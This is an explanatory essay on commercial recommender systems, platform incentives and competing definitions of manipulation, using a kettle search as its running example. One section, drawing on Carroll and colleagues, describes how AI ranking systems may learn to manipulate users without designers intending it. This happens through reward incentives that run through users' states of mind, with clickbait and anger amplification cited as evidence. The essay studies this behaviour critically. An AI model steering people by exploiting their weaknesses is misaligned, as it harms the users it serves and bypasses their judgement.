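# Recommendations on commercial platforms: whose interests they serve and where they risk manipulating users

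## What is a commercial recommendation, and who has a stake in it?

A recommender system automatically selects or orders what a platform shows a user. Online shops use recommender systems to rank products, travel sites to rank hotels, social networks to fill feeds, and music services to choose the next song. Advertising businesses use them to decide who sees which advertisement. The idea predates the web. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that asked people questions, sorted them into types according to their answers and suggested books to suit. Use of recommender systems grew quickly in the 1990s, as online services spread and their catalogues became too large for anyone to browse. On commercial platforms, the company that runs the system earns money from what users do next. The company's interests often match the user's, since both benefit when a shopper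 quickly finds and buys the right product, but sometimes they differ, and the user often cannot tell when they do.

### One search for a kettle

When a shopper types "kettle" into Amazon's search box, software chooses which completions to suggest. The results then appear in Amazon's default order, called "Featured". Amazon's help page *Searching and Browsing for Items* lists some of the factors behind this order: how often people buy an item, its title, price and description, whether it is available, how fast it would arrive and what shipping costs. The order also depends on the shopper's earlier clicks and purchases, and on Amazon's guess about whether an item will interest them. The shopper can instead sort by price, average review, date of arrival or recent sales.

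Some of the kettles in the results are labelled "Sponsored" because their sellers have paid for their position. Most advertising in Amazon's European store consists of such sponsored products and brands, according to the company's *EU DSA Risk Assessment Report* (2025), prepared under the Digital Services Act (the EU's 2022 law on online platforms). These advertisements typically respond to the customer's search query or the product page the customer is viewing. The grocery platform Instacart puts banner advertisements before everything else and places sponsored products among the ordinary results, according to its *Search results priority*. The sample page there shows a banner, two sponsored products and one product marked "Buy it again" before the first unlabelled item.

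Amazon continues to select what shoppers see after they open the page of a single kettle. Several sellers may stock the same model, and Amazon displays one of their offers more prominently than the rest, in what sellers call the "buy box". Amazon says its criteria are a low price including delivery, fast delivery, good customer service and a record of keeping delivery promises. Amazon also ranks the customer reviews. If its fraud-detection tools give moderate grounds to suspect that a review is fake, Amazon moves the review to the bottom of the list, and if the grounds are strong, it removes the review. The page may also display products that people commonly buy with the kettle. If the shopper leaves without buying anything, the kettle they looked at may influence what Amazon recommends on the next visit.

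The Digital Services Act, in the text from the Council of the European Union, defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to users or to prioritise it, including "as a result of a search initiated by the recipient of the service". The definition also covers any other way of determining the order or prominence of what appears. Search ranking is therefore recommendation in the legal sense, although in everyday speech perhaps only the "bought together" row would count. There is a good reason to include search, because the platform still decides which kettles someone sees first when they type "kettle".

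The legal definition is narrower than ordinary usage in that it applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information at the request of their users and disseminate it to the public. A shop that lists only its own stock does not obviously fit this description, and neither does a film service with a licensed catalogue. Ordinary usage includes both, and both may rank items with the same techniques as online platforms.

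Under the Act's separate definition of an advertisement, the platform must present the message "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". A sponsored listing for a kettle clearly qualifies. A listing that ranks highly because the platform earns more on each sale seems not to, since nobody has paid specifically for the promotion. Shoppers can therefore use the "Sponsored" label to see which sellers bought their positions, but not which products are most profitable for the platform.

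### How a platform builds the list

Most of these lists come from roughly the same process, which begins by gathering candidates, the items that could appear at all. *Amazon Algorithm A9*, a guide from Amalytix, a company that serves Amazon sellers, describes a "match set" of products that fit the meaning of the query, have an offer a customer can buy and are not blocked for quality problems. A kettle that fails at this stage will not appear, however well it would have scored. Platforms also use this stage to deliberately exclude items. For example, Amazon says that when a customer views a product containing an ingredient for explosives, its systems will not recommend other such products.

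A model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. Depending on the platform, the response might be a click, a purchase or minutes of viewing. The system turns each prediction into a score, which may also include what the platform would earn, and sorts the candidates by score. If the model gives one kettle a 4 percent chance of a purchase and another a 3 percent chance, and nothing else affects the score, the first kettle ranks higher. The platform then displays the list and records what the user does.

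This last step supplies the data for the next round of predictions. In a description of its profiling written for EU regulators, Amazon (2026) says it observes customers' orders, page views, searches, returns, and use of content such as Prime Video films and Kindle books. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour. Amazon says that it keeps these profiles for no more than 13 months and that customers can opt out of recommendations that rely on them. Some of its recommendations involve no profiling, such as those based only on the product page a customer has open.

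One of two well-known ways to make the prediction is content-based filtering, which compares the features of items. The music service Pandora, for instance, describes each song by a long list of attributes and builds a station from songs that resemble the listener's starting choice. This method needs little information about the listener, but its recommendations tend to stay close to what the listener already likes.

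Collaborative filtering instead uses patterns across people. If many customers who bought one book also bought another, the system suggests the second book to the next person who buys the first, without using any information about either book's contents. It works poorly for new users and new products, which have no history to learn from. Large platforms usually combine the two approaches.

The "Other customers also bought" suggestions in Amazon's bookstore are an example of collaborative filtering. Tech Policy Press' *Auditing Amazon Recommender Systems*, a study of these suggestions and those at the French bookseller Fnac, argues that using the method in a bookstore is an editorial choice. That seems right, because even if the purchase pattern is a plain fact about customers, someone at the company decided that it should determine which books a reader sees.

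Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful recommendation. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) point out in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* that "find good items" is too vague an instruction to build from. A designer has to specify the range of options, what makes a recommendation good and how to measure performance. In a shop, a good recommendation may be one that ends in a purchase. On a news site, it may be a relevant article, with relevance measured by clicks. For a hotel search, it is harder to define because it depends on what the traveller is trying to do. All of these measures leave something out. A purchase is decent evidence that somebody wanted a kettle, but it does not show whether a cheaper one would have served as well. Amazon says it also considers return rates, which capture some regret after the sale.

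Recorded behaviour is also limited because users can respond only to what they see. A kettle on the ninth page of results will get few clicks however good it is. This makes it difficult to judge a ranking by how often people follow it. Amazon reports that the vast majority of customers who compare all the offers for a product choose the featured one, and treats this as confirmation that it predicts their preferences well. That may be true, but Amazon also displayed that offer prominently, so we cannot tell from this figure whether customers chose it because the prediction was good or because the offer was prominent.

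### Who wants what

Four parties have a direct stake in where the kettles appear: the user, the seller, the advertiser and the platform.

A user shopping for a kettle wants a suitable one at a fair price, without a long search. On other platforms, the user may want entertainment, news or contact with friends, and it is less clear what a good result would be.

Sellers want buyers to see their products, just as musicians and video makers want an audience. Many of them can hardly do business without prominent placement. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021) reported that small businesses felt they had to be on Amazon to sell online in the United States, and that once there they needed either a high ranking or sponsored listings.

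Advertisers pay for access to people who are likely to respond. In a shop, the advertiser is often a seller who buys a position for a product already in the catalogue. In a social feed, the advertiser is separate from the people whose posts the user came to see. A lender may advertise between holiday photographs, for example, to a user who has no wish to hear from lenders.

The platform, finally, wants income now and users who come back. It differs from the other three in that it controls the system.

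*Value and Impact of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2022) lists consumers, suppliers, the providers of the recommendations, and society as stakeholders. It includes society because a large news or social media service can affect people beyond its own users. It does not list advertisers separately, but doing so helps on commercial platforms, since an advertiser can pay for a person's attention without offering anything the person was looking for.

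Their example of a hotel booking site shows how these interests conflict. Each hotel wants to appear often, and a chain may particularly want to promote a property with too many empty rooms. The site may prefer to promote the hotels that bring it the highest margin or commission, while the guest wants the hotel that suits them best. Jannach and Zanker argue that the site cannot serve only its own interests. If it neglects guests, fewer will book and its recommendations will lose credibility. Hotels will also become dissatisfied in the long run if the site neglects them. These risks constrain the site only if people notice the neglect, and a guest who has a pleasant enough stay may never learn that a better hotel at the same price was far down the list.

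One company can also hold several of these roles at once. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report Annex 1* (2026), a filing under the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms, describes a single store that sells independent sellers' products, goods that Amazon buys and resells, and Amazon's own brands. Amazon therefore ranks its competitors' products alongside its own and could place its own above comparable ones, a practice called self-preferencing. The company says that all offers for a product compete for the featured position on the same criteria, and that its retail business has offers on fewer than 5 percent of the products with a featured offer. That percentage counts products, not sales, so it does not show what share of purchases comes from Amazon itself.

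### How platforms earn, and what this rewards

Platforms earn money in four main ways, and each one gives them a reason to prefer a different kind of ranking.

A retailer that sells its own stock keeps the margin, which is the difference between what it pays for a kettle and what it charges. It gains when shoppers choose the products with the widest margins. These are not necessarily the most expensive, and shoppers cannot know which they are.

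A marketplace takes a commission on other companies' sales, so it first wants a sale to happen, which is usually what the shopper wants too. But a percentage commission is worth more on expensive goods. At 10 percent, a €60 kettle brings the platform €6 and a €25 kettle brings €2.50. Where commission rates vary between sellers, the platform also has a reason to favour those who pay higher rates.

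But platforms also want customers to return. Amazon says it will not feature an offer if it learns that a reputable competing store sells the same product for less, because overpriced offers drive customers away. This policy protects shoppers from paying too much for a particular kettle, but it does not determine whether the €60 kettle or the €25 one should come first.

A free social network funded by advertising can sell more advertisements when people stay longer, and it can charge more for them if it knows who is likely to respond. Amazon argues that its case is very different because advertising is not its main source of revenue and its customers come to shop, not to scroll. This is partly right, since a shop gains little from keeping someone on a product page for an hour. But selling positions gives a shop an incentive not to rank products highly for free, because a seller whose product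 already ranks first presumably has less reason to pay for a place at the top.

A subscription service collects the same fee whichever film or song a customer chooses, so its main concern is keeping the customer from cancelling. Cancellations are rare and come late, so they are hard to optimise for directly. As Jannach and Zanker note, companies therefore often use engagement (measured behaviour such as clicks and viewing time) as a proxy, expecting that people who use a service more often are less likely to leave it. A subscription platform can therefore pursue much the same metrics as one funded by advertising, though for a different reason.

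Many companies combine these sources of income. When someone searches for a kettle on Amazon, the company can earn a retail margin, a commission or an advertising fee, and the shopper may also pay for a Prime subscription. A platform's sources of income suggest where its interests might diverge from the user's, but they don't show how it has set up its ranking. Companies treat those details as trade secrets, as Milano and colleagues observe, so outsiders have to rely on experiments, audits, court records and whatever the companies choose to disclose.

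### Every list has an order

Jannach and Zanker write that recommender systems influence users' choices "as a matter of principle", whether or not they achieve what their designers intended. Any other way of ordering products also influences choices. Sorting kettles by price helps the makers of cheap kettles and hurts those whose products cost more and last longer. Sorting by sales helps whatever is already popular. Alphabetical order would reward companies for choosing names that begin with A, and a random order would treat sellers equally but leave shoppers to search the whole catalogue. Shopkeepers faced the same problem long before the internet because they had to choose which products to put at eye level.

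Influence alone is not grounds for complaint against a recommender system. Using personal data to predict what someone will like is not objectionable merely because it affects their choice, since a shopper may be glad of a list that begins with kettles they would want. A more serious charge is that a platform steers shoppers by ordering, pricing or presenting options in ways that shift their choices towards another party's gain. On most accounts, whether steering is also manipulation depends on whether it engages the shopper's judgement or bypasses it.

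## When does a recommendation become manipulation?

Suppose a shop lists a €60 kettle above a €25 one because it earns a percentage commission, which is larger on the more expensive kettle. Everything on the page is true, the cheaper kettle appears a few rows down, and the shopper can sort by price. The shop has steered the shopper, but scholars disagree about whether it has also manipulated them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several competing types of definition, along with the view that no definition is possible.

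Most writers place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Many harmless influences, such as a cheerful voice or an attractive shop window, also fall between the two, and writers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from these.

### The kettle under five accounts

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice. The word also makes manipulation a matter of degree. For Sunstein, subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, while a road sign warning of deer clearly isn't. His borderline cases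 include redesigning a website to attract customers to its most expensive products, which is close to the kettle example. Whether the kettle ranking is manipulative then depends on how people shop. It leaves their deliberation mostly intact if they compare several kettles before buying, but if they take whatever comes first, the shop is profiting from their failure to deliberate.

Cass Sunstein instead calls manipulation "a form of trickery" that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice (*Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein*, American Academy of Sciences and Letters, 2026). This definition seems harder to apply to a shop that lists the kettle first without saying why.

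*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their choice. The shopper can see that the €60 kettle comes first, but has no easy way to learn that the commission put it there. If the shop is also relying on people's habit of choosing from the top of a list, the ranking seems to fit the whole definition.

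It is less clear how much has to be hidden from users for a recommendation to count as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running, and that it is not obvious which of these matters. Most shoppers presumably know that shops want to make money, but few would know that a kettle is listed first for that reason.

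Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes manipulation as adjusting three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. People should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant. They should most want to do what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from these ideals, which does not require lying. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago succeeds largely by drawing attention to things that prove nothing, such as a misplaced handkerchief.

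The top position in a list also draws attention. On Noggle's account, the shop acts manipulatively if it believes the €25 kettle would suit most shoppers just as well but uses the top position to make the €60 kettle seem more relevant than it is. A shop that sincerely thinks the €60 kettle is better for its customers does not act manipulatively, even if it is wrong, because it is not trying to mislead them. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025), which restates the theory, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Shoppers make such a mistake if they take first place as a sign of quality rather than as a sales pitch.

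Anne Barnhill, another philosopher, also holds that a manipulated person falls short of ideals. Her definition, as quoted by Sunstein, adds that they must do so in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or probably not in the present context. The quality of the kettles therefore matters more than the shop's motive. If both work equally well and last equally long, the shopper has lost €35 and the shop has probably manipulated them. If the more expensive one lasts three times as long, the shop probably has not manipulated them, even though it ranked that kettle first for the commission.

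Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp developed their account in the 1980s to explain when a patient's consent to treatment is valid. Under one of their tests, a welcome offer is compatible with a person's autonomy unless some other influence controls their response, and an unwelcome offer is compatible with it if the person can reasonably easily resist. Offers of ordinary goods usually pass, but offers that promise relief from a harm, such as debt or illness, are harder to resist. A kettle shown to someone who searched for kettles passes easily, so this is the most lenient of the five verdicts. But Faden and Beauchamp also object to influence that aims to stop people from substantially understanding what they are doing, and a shop that disguised its ranking might fail for that reason.

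The accounts disagree more sharply if the facts change. If the shop adds a prominent notice that it ranks products partly by what it earns on them, the influence is no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues' definition no longer applies. Barnhill's still does if shoppers keep overpaying. If there is no notice but the €60 kettle is the better buy, Susser and colleagues' definition applies because shoppers cannot see why the kettle comes first, but Barnhill's does not. If the product is instead a loan offered to someone who is behind on the rent, Faden and Beauchamp's test gives reason for concern even if the lender hides nothing.

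### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Whether manipulation has to be hidden matters for platforms because labels and notices are a common remedy. If it has to be hidden, a clear enough notice ends it, but if it can be done openly, a platform could disclose everything and still manipulate people.

Recent work often leaves open whether manipulation must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulation by language models, describes manipulation as "often" covert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulation and can hardly fail to notice. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) describes a marketing expert who has no plans for children but keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she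 begins to have doubts anyway. Klenk thinks the advertisements manipulate her despite her knowledge.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that someone who notices an influence and gives in was either coerced or acted on a bad reason. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues hold that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. That distinction seems too simple for the marketing expert, who never agreed to the influence but still has every option open.

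Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend partly on how alert the target is. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. On this view, the salesman has not manipulated the buyer. The buyer may even seem to have a duty to be alert, and Klenk worries that governments would then prefer educating the public to restraining the people who exploit it. Defenders could avoid this objection by defining manipulation as an attempt at hidden influence, but Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reserve the word for attempts that succeed.

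### Deception, coercion, bad deals and salesmanship

To deceive someone is to try to make them believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, since a manipulator can also use the truth. For example, someone who does not want a friend to board a plane can mention real, recent crashes. The shop would be deceiving people if it invented a previous price of €90 for the kettle. It makes no claim just by ordering a list, but it would if it added a heading such as "best value".

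Coercion reduces a person's acceptable options to one. It leaves their judgement intact and relies on it, because the victim has to recognise that only one option is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine can have coercive power over users who depend on it, since it can hide results to suit its own objectives. A shop that dropped the €25 kettle from its results would come closer to coercing shoppers, but only those with nowhere else to look.

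A shopper can get a bad deal without being manipulated, for example by comparing both kettles, paying €35 more for a nicer colour and later regretting it. It is also hard to say how much a ranking harms someone. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. But it is unclear whether a shopper without the ranking would have had a random order, a competitor's ranking or no platform at all. The €60 kettle's position could look harmful compared with a ranking by value for money, but harmless compared with a random order.

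Ordinary salesmanship is the hardest of these to separate from manipulation. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. In the dispute that followed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued in the 1980s that advertising can manipulate when it works by something other than information. But Robert Arrington had argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips later collected a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power.

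Sunstein points out that everyone knows a car company wants to sell cars, and that by convention it may show a glamorous couple stepping out of one without giving reasons to buy it. This defence depends on the audience recognising a sales pitch. It works well for a billboard and fairly well for a listing marked "Sponsored", but less well for a default ranking, which shoppers may take as the shop's honest answer to their search.

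The shop could also argue that some kettle has to be listed first. The Stanford entry answers a similar defence with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, a shop cannot avoid influencing people through the order of its list, but this alone does not justify choosing an order that exploits them.

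### Does anyone have to intend it?

Sunstein says manipulation requires an intentional manipulator. Cold weather can change what people do without engaging their capacity to reflect, but it seems odd to say the weather manipulates them. Faden and Beauchamp also include intention in their definition, and Noggle's 1996 paper defines manipulative action as an attempt. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's theory "influencer-centered" because it defines manipulative acts by how the influencer intends to change the other person's attitudes.

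Intention is easy to identify when an employee moves the €60 kettle to the top by hand, but harder when the shop trains a ranking system on clicks and purchases. Suppose the engineers ask only for more revenue per search. Putting more expensive kettles first raises revenue because people on phones rarely scroll, so the system ranks those kettles first. Hurried shoppers then pay just as much as they would if someone had decided to exploit them.

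Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a diagram with points for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, and arrows for what affects what. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind.

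For example, a feed might choose a post for a user at each step and receive rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …. If the system maximises each reward separately, it gains by choosing posts that get a response from the user as they are now. If it maximises the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, it can also gain by making the user easier to get a response from later. Systems that maximise rewards over a longer period therefore have more opportunities to manipulate.

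Carroll and colleagues treat intent separately from incentives, because a system may never learn to act on the incentives it has. They say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not require consciousness, and it excludes accidents, such as a harmful ranking that a system tries once at random while learning.

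One of the more precise tests of intent reviewed in the paper, by co-author Hal Ashton, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The kettle system arguably meets all four when it sells the €60 kettle. But it predicts only purchases, and may have no representation of whether a shopper thought carefully. It could therefore intend the sale without intending to bypass anyone's judgement.

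Another test they discuss is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Engineers could retrain the kettle system on simulated shoppers who read every row before choosing. If the system then stopped favouring the more expensive kettle, that would suggest its ranking had depended on shoppers not reading every row.

Some evidence suggests that real systems learn such behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that social media companies have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that their recommender systems had been promoting them. They treat this evidence cautiously, because the way people share posts could produce a similar pattern, and outside researchers rarely get the access needed to check. They conclude that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. They say that designers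 are responsible for the safety of their systems either way.

According to Klenk, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do something by some method and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there are to do it. Klenk calls this careless influence. For example, the designers of the meditation app Headspace manipulate users if they choose whatever reminders increase engagement, but not if they choose reminders because these show users that they have reason to meditate. The shop with the kettles is careless in this sense, because it would put the €60 kettle first whether or not that position gave the shopper useful information. Klenk's account requires the shop to have an aim, but wanting more revenue is enough, even without a plan to exploit anyone.

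One objection is that this makes much ordinary commerce manipulative, since sellers generally choose whatever sells. Klenk accepts this and replies that "manipulative" need not mean "wrong". Parents often influence young children without giving them reasons, and he suspects that this is often permissible. The reply is consistent, but it makes the word less useful. If most shop displays are manipulative, we need a further test to identify the objectionable ones.

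Klenk also suggests that machines may be unable to influence people in any other way, because most machines cannot grasp what a reason is. Klenk wrote this in 2021, and it fits systems that predict clicks better than it fits current chat assistants, which can explain the case for either kettle. But an assistant that can give good reasons for a recommendation may have chosen it on some other basis.

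A position between Klenk's and the stricter ones seems most useful for platforms. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A shop that doesn't know why its ranking works may not count as manipulative by this standard. But if it learns from its own tests that the ranking earns more because hurried shoppers overpay, and keeps the ranking anyway, it can no longer claim that the overpaying is unintended.

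### Manipulation for a person's own good

Now suppose the shop puts the €25 kettle first because it uses less electricity, but does not tell shoppers why. On Barnhill's definition this is probably not manipulation, because shoppers save money, which is in their interest. Sunstein objects that a seller can manipulate someone into buying a car they end up enjoying, and that this is still manipulation even if it may be justified. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a later reply to critics, Sunstein (2016) recommends separating the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it might be justified anyway. Barnhill's definition partly combines them, since it makes the likely effect on the person part of what manipulation is.

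*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons for thinking manipulation wrong. The Kantian reason is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist reason, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that it replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their lives. Susser and colleagues consider the threat to autonomy a deeper harm than any economic loss.

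The welfarist objection weakens if the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person. Sunstein notes that a smoker who desperately wants to quit might benefit a great deal from manipulation. A shop, however, profits from shoppers' choices and knows less than they do about what they need, though it may know which kettles customers return. Sunstein also thinks it is reasonable to ask why a manipulator did not simply inform or persuade. The shop could have written "uses less electricity" beside the kettle at almost no cost.

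Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish deciding autonomously from having a right to be treated as someone who can. A website designed to mislead people violates this right even if experienced users are not fooled. By the same reasoning, a shop that sets out to exploit hurried shoppers can wrong someone who scrolls past a €60 kettle and buys a cheaper one.

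People can also ask to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who wants a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Sunstein argues that a person's consent can justify manipulation but that transparency alone cannot. On this view, a shopper who turns on a setting that puts energy-saving products first has no grounds for complaint, but a shop that only publishes its ranking policy on a help page does not have its shoppers' consent.

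## How can the settings be sorted?

Besides ranking kettles for a shopper who searches for them, commercial platforms recommend things to people who have not asked, match people with employers, and choose the next film for customers who have already paid. A ranking rule that would mislead a shopper may be harmless in a film catalogue, so it helps to sort the settings before judging them. A legal scholar has sorted them by what the user is doing when the recommendation appears, and a group of computer scientists has sorted them by whose benefit the system takes into account.

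### What the user is looking for

Karina Grisse, a legal scholar at the University of Cologne, divides recommendations into related and unrelated ones in a 2023 study of EU civil law. A related recommendation matches what the user is currently searching for or viewing. On Amazon, these include the results of a search for a smartphone and the similar phones, cases, earphones and screen protectors shown on a phone's page. Grisse also counts the posts in a social network's feed and the stories on a news site as related, because people visit those sites to see posts and news.

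An unrelated recommendation reaches a user who is looking for something else. The typical case is an advertisement between friends' posts or beside a news story. Grisse also includes the fixed rows on a shop's home page, such as Amazon's "Keep shopping for" and "Top Deal". Amazon bases some of these rows on the customer's earlier behaviour and shows others to everyone, but both kinds count as unrelated. Even if a customer searched for phones last week, a row of phones on the home page is not a response to what they are looking for now. Grisse concedes that the distinction can be unclear, and it is for a customer who opened the home page to keep looking for a phone.

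### Which recommendations Grisse objects to

Grisse wants to protect private autonomy, the freedom to shape one's own legal relations, for example by deciding what to buy and from whom. European private law treats such a decision as autonomous if the person was informed and free from certain kinds of influence. She takes typical features of manipulation from the philosophical accounts, rather than choosing a single definition, and asks which recommendations have them.

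In Grisse's view, someone who types a search query is asking for a recommendation and expects the top results to be relevant or good value. If other criteria secretly dominate the order, the top position gives the user a false belief, and she considers the ranking misleading and manipulative. For example, a platform might promote products it especially wants to sell, accept money for a higher position, or list overpriced items so that average prices look acceptable. That everyone knows the platform wants to make money is no excuse, because a seller can want money and still serve its customers well. Grisse usually sees no problem if the platform makes the unexpected criterion clear.

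By this standard, a shop that puts the €60 kettle first because of the commission manipulates its shoppers unless it tells them. It is less clear whether the shop manipulates them if commission is a small part of a score that mostly reflects relevance. Grisse objects to hidden criteria that dominate a ranking, but does not say how much weight is too much.

She has no objection to recommendations of similar products and accessories, which help people compare and are easy to ignore. She also accepts "bestseller" labels if they are true, although they may draw on people's tendency to follow the crowd. High sales are some evidence that a product is good, provided that some buyers looked into it first, and the book and music trades have long published bestseller lists. This defence is weaker when the platform's own ranking produced the sales.

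Grisse thinks Noggle and Barnhill would probably count ordinary advertisements in a feed as manipulative, because they pull attention away from what the person came to see. She prefers Sunstein's test, under which it matters whether people recognise an advertisement and know what it is for. Users are accustomed to advertisements and can generally resist them. Targeting makes an advertisement more tempting, but she argues that an offer does not control people just because it interests them.

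Grisse makes two exceptions. One is advertising based on an emotion the platform detects, perhaps from a user's posts, tone of voice or mouse movements. A platform could show a meditation app to someone who is stressed, or overpriced cosmetics to a teenage girl who feels insecure. People in such a state are more likely to buy on impulse, and Grisse takes the choice to target by emotion as a sign of intent to exploit this. She doubts that a notice would help much. Telling users that they see the app because they are stressed would not reveal how the advertisement works on them, because it leaves out that the platform thinks they are desperate enough for relief to pay €25 a month.

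The other exception is a harm-alleviating offer, one that promises relief from a problem such as debt or illness, when the platform uses a person's profile to show it to them while they are doing something else. Someone reading the news who sees an advertisement for a loan may suddenly be reminded of their debts. They are less likely to ignore it than an advertisement for shoes, and the anxiety it causes may lead to a worse decision. People who look for a loan themselves have had a chance to prepare, so the same offer can be acceptable in search results but manipulative in a feed.

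Grisse also holds that manipulation requires intention. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts of manipulation assume an intention or attitude that nobody can identify in many cases of algorithmic curation. Intention is easier to identify when a company decides to target stressed people than when a system learns from clicks whom to target.

### Choices that bind nobody

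Grisse concludes, however, that recommendations within a subscription do not endanger private autonomy, even if the service bases them on the subscriber's mood. A subscriber who picks a film on Netflix or a song on Spotify does not enter into a contract by doing so, and can stop at any time. Purchases are harder to undo. Buyers can withdraw from many online contracts, but only for a limited time, and they may have to pay for return shipping.

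This is reasonable as an answer about contracts, but subscribers can still lose something. A bad film can waste an evening, and the service may have its own reasons for suggesting it. Spotify, for instance, has said that the cost of content and its potential to earn the company money may influence some recommendations. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) describes this statement as unusually open for the industry. The same qualification would also seem to excuse most of what happens in a free feed, since people don't sign a contract when they scroll.

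### Whose benefit the system takes into account

The computer scientists' scheme, from Burke and Abdollahpouri's *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2017), represents each recommender system as a triple ⟨C, P, S⟩. C stands for the consumers who receive recommendations, P for the providers who supply the recommended items, and S for the system, meaning the platform itself. Small signs on each letter show how that party's utility, or benefit, enters into the recommendations.

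A plus sign marks an active party and a minus sign a passive one. Consumers are active if they enter a query and passive if recommendations appear unprompted. Providers are active if they can specify which consumers they want to reach. The subscript p, for "personalised", means the system tries to suit that party's preferences, and n, for "neutral", means it does not. The platform has three possible subscripts. It is neutral (Sₙ) if it gains nothing from recommending one item over another. It has an aggregate interest (Sₐ) if its benefit comes from the combined benefits of the other parties, as when it earns a commission on each sale. It has a targeted interest (Sₜ) if it pursues a goal of its own, as an educational site does when it follows a curriculum in suggesting lessons.

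The textbook recommender system is ⟨Cₚ⁻, Pₙ⁻, Sₙ⟩, which means the customer has not asked for anything, the list suits the customer's tastes, the sellers have no say in who sees it, and the platform has no preference about which product sells. If we leave out lists that ignore the customer's tastes, there are 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 possible types. Burke and Abdollahpouri found that researchers had given substantial attention to only two of them, the textbook type and systems that match people with each other.

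*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) explains more exactly what changes when other parties' interests count. A recommender system gives each item a score for each user. In a purely user-oriented system, the scores follow the user's preferences. If the user's response to one item, such as a rating, is at least as high as to another, the first item's score is also at least as high. This rule need not hold once the score reflects someone else's interests. A shop breaks it by listing the €60 kettle above a €25 one that the shopper would prefer. Breaking the rule is not always objectionable, since a craft marketplace might do so to give new sellers a chance.

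The table applies the scheme to a shop, a job board and a social feed.

| What the user sees | Consumers | Providers | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results for "kettle" | Cₚ⁺ (they search, and their tastes count) | Pₙ⁻ (sellers do not choose who sees them) | Sₐ if it earns on every sale, Sₜ if it favours the sales that earn it most |
| Sponsored kettles | Cₚ⁺ | Pₙ⁺ (sellers bid for searches) | Sₐ |
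| Suggested jobs | Cₚ⁻ (suggestions come unprompted) | Pₚ⁻ (employers' preferences count too) | Sₙ, or Sₜ if it aims at fair outcomes |
| Ordinary posts in a feed | Cₚ⁻ | Pₙ⁻ | Sₐ or Sₜ |
| Display advertisements in a feed | Cₚ⁻ | Pₚ⁺ (advertisers choose an audience and bid) | Sₐ |

One page of kettles therefore contains two types of recommendation. The platform's letter is harder to assign because the scheme changed between the two papers. Burke and Abdollahpouri use Sₐ for a system that favours high-margin products. In the later paper, Abdollahpouri and colleagues use Sₜ for a system that steers demand towards profitable items, and for a hotel site whose commissions vary between properties. The later usage seems better because it separates a shop that profits whenever customers find something they like from one that profits more when they choose particular products.

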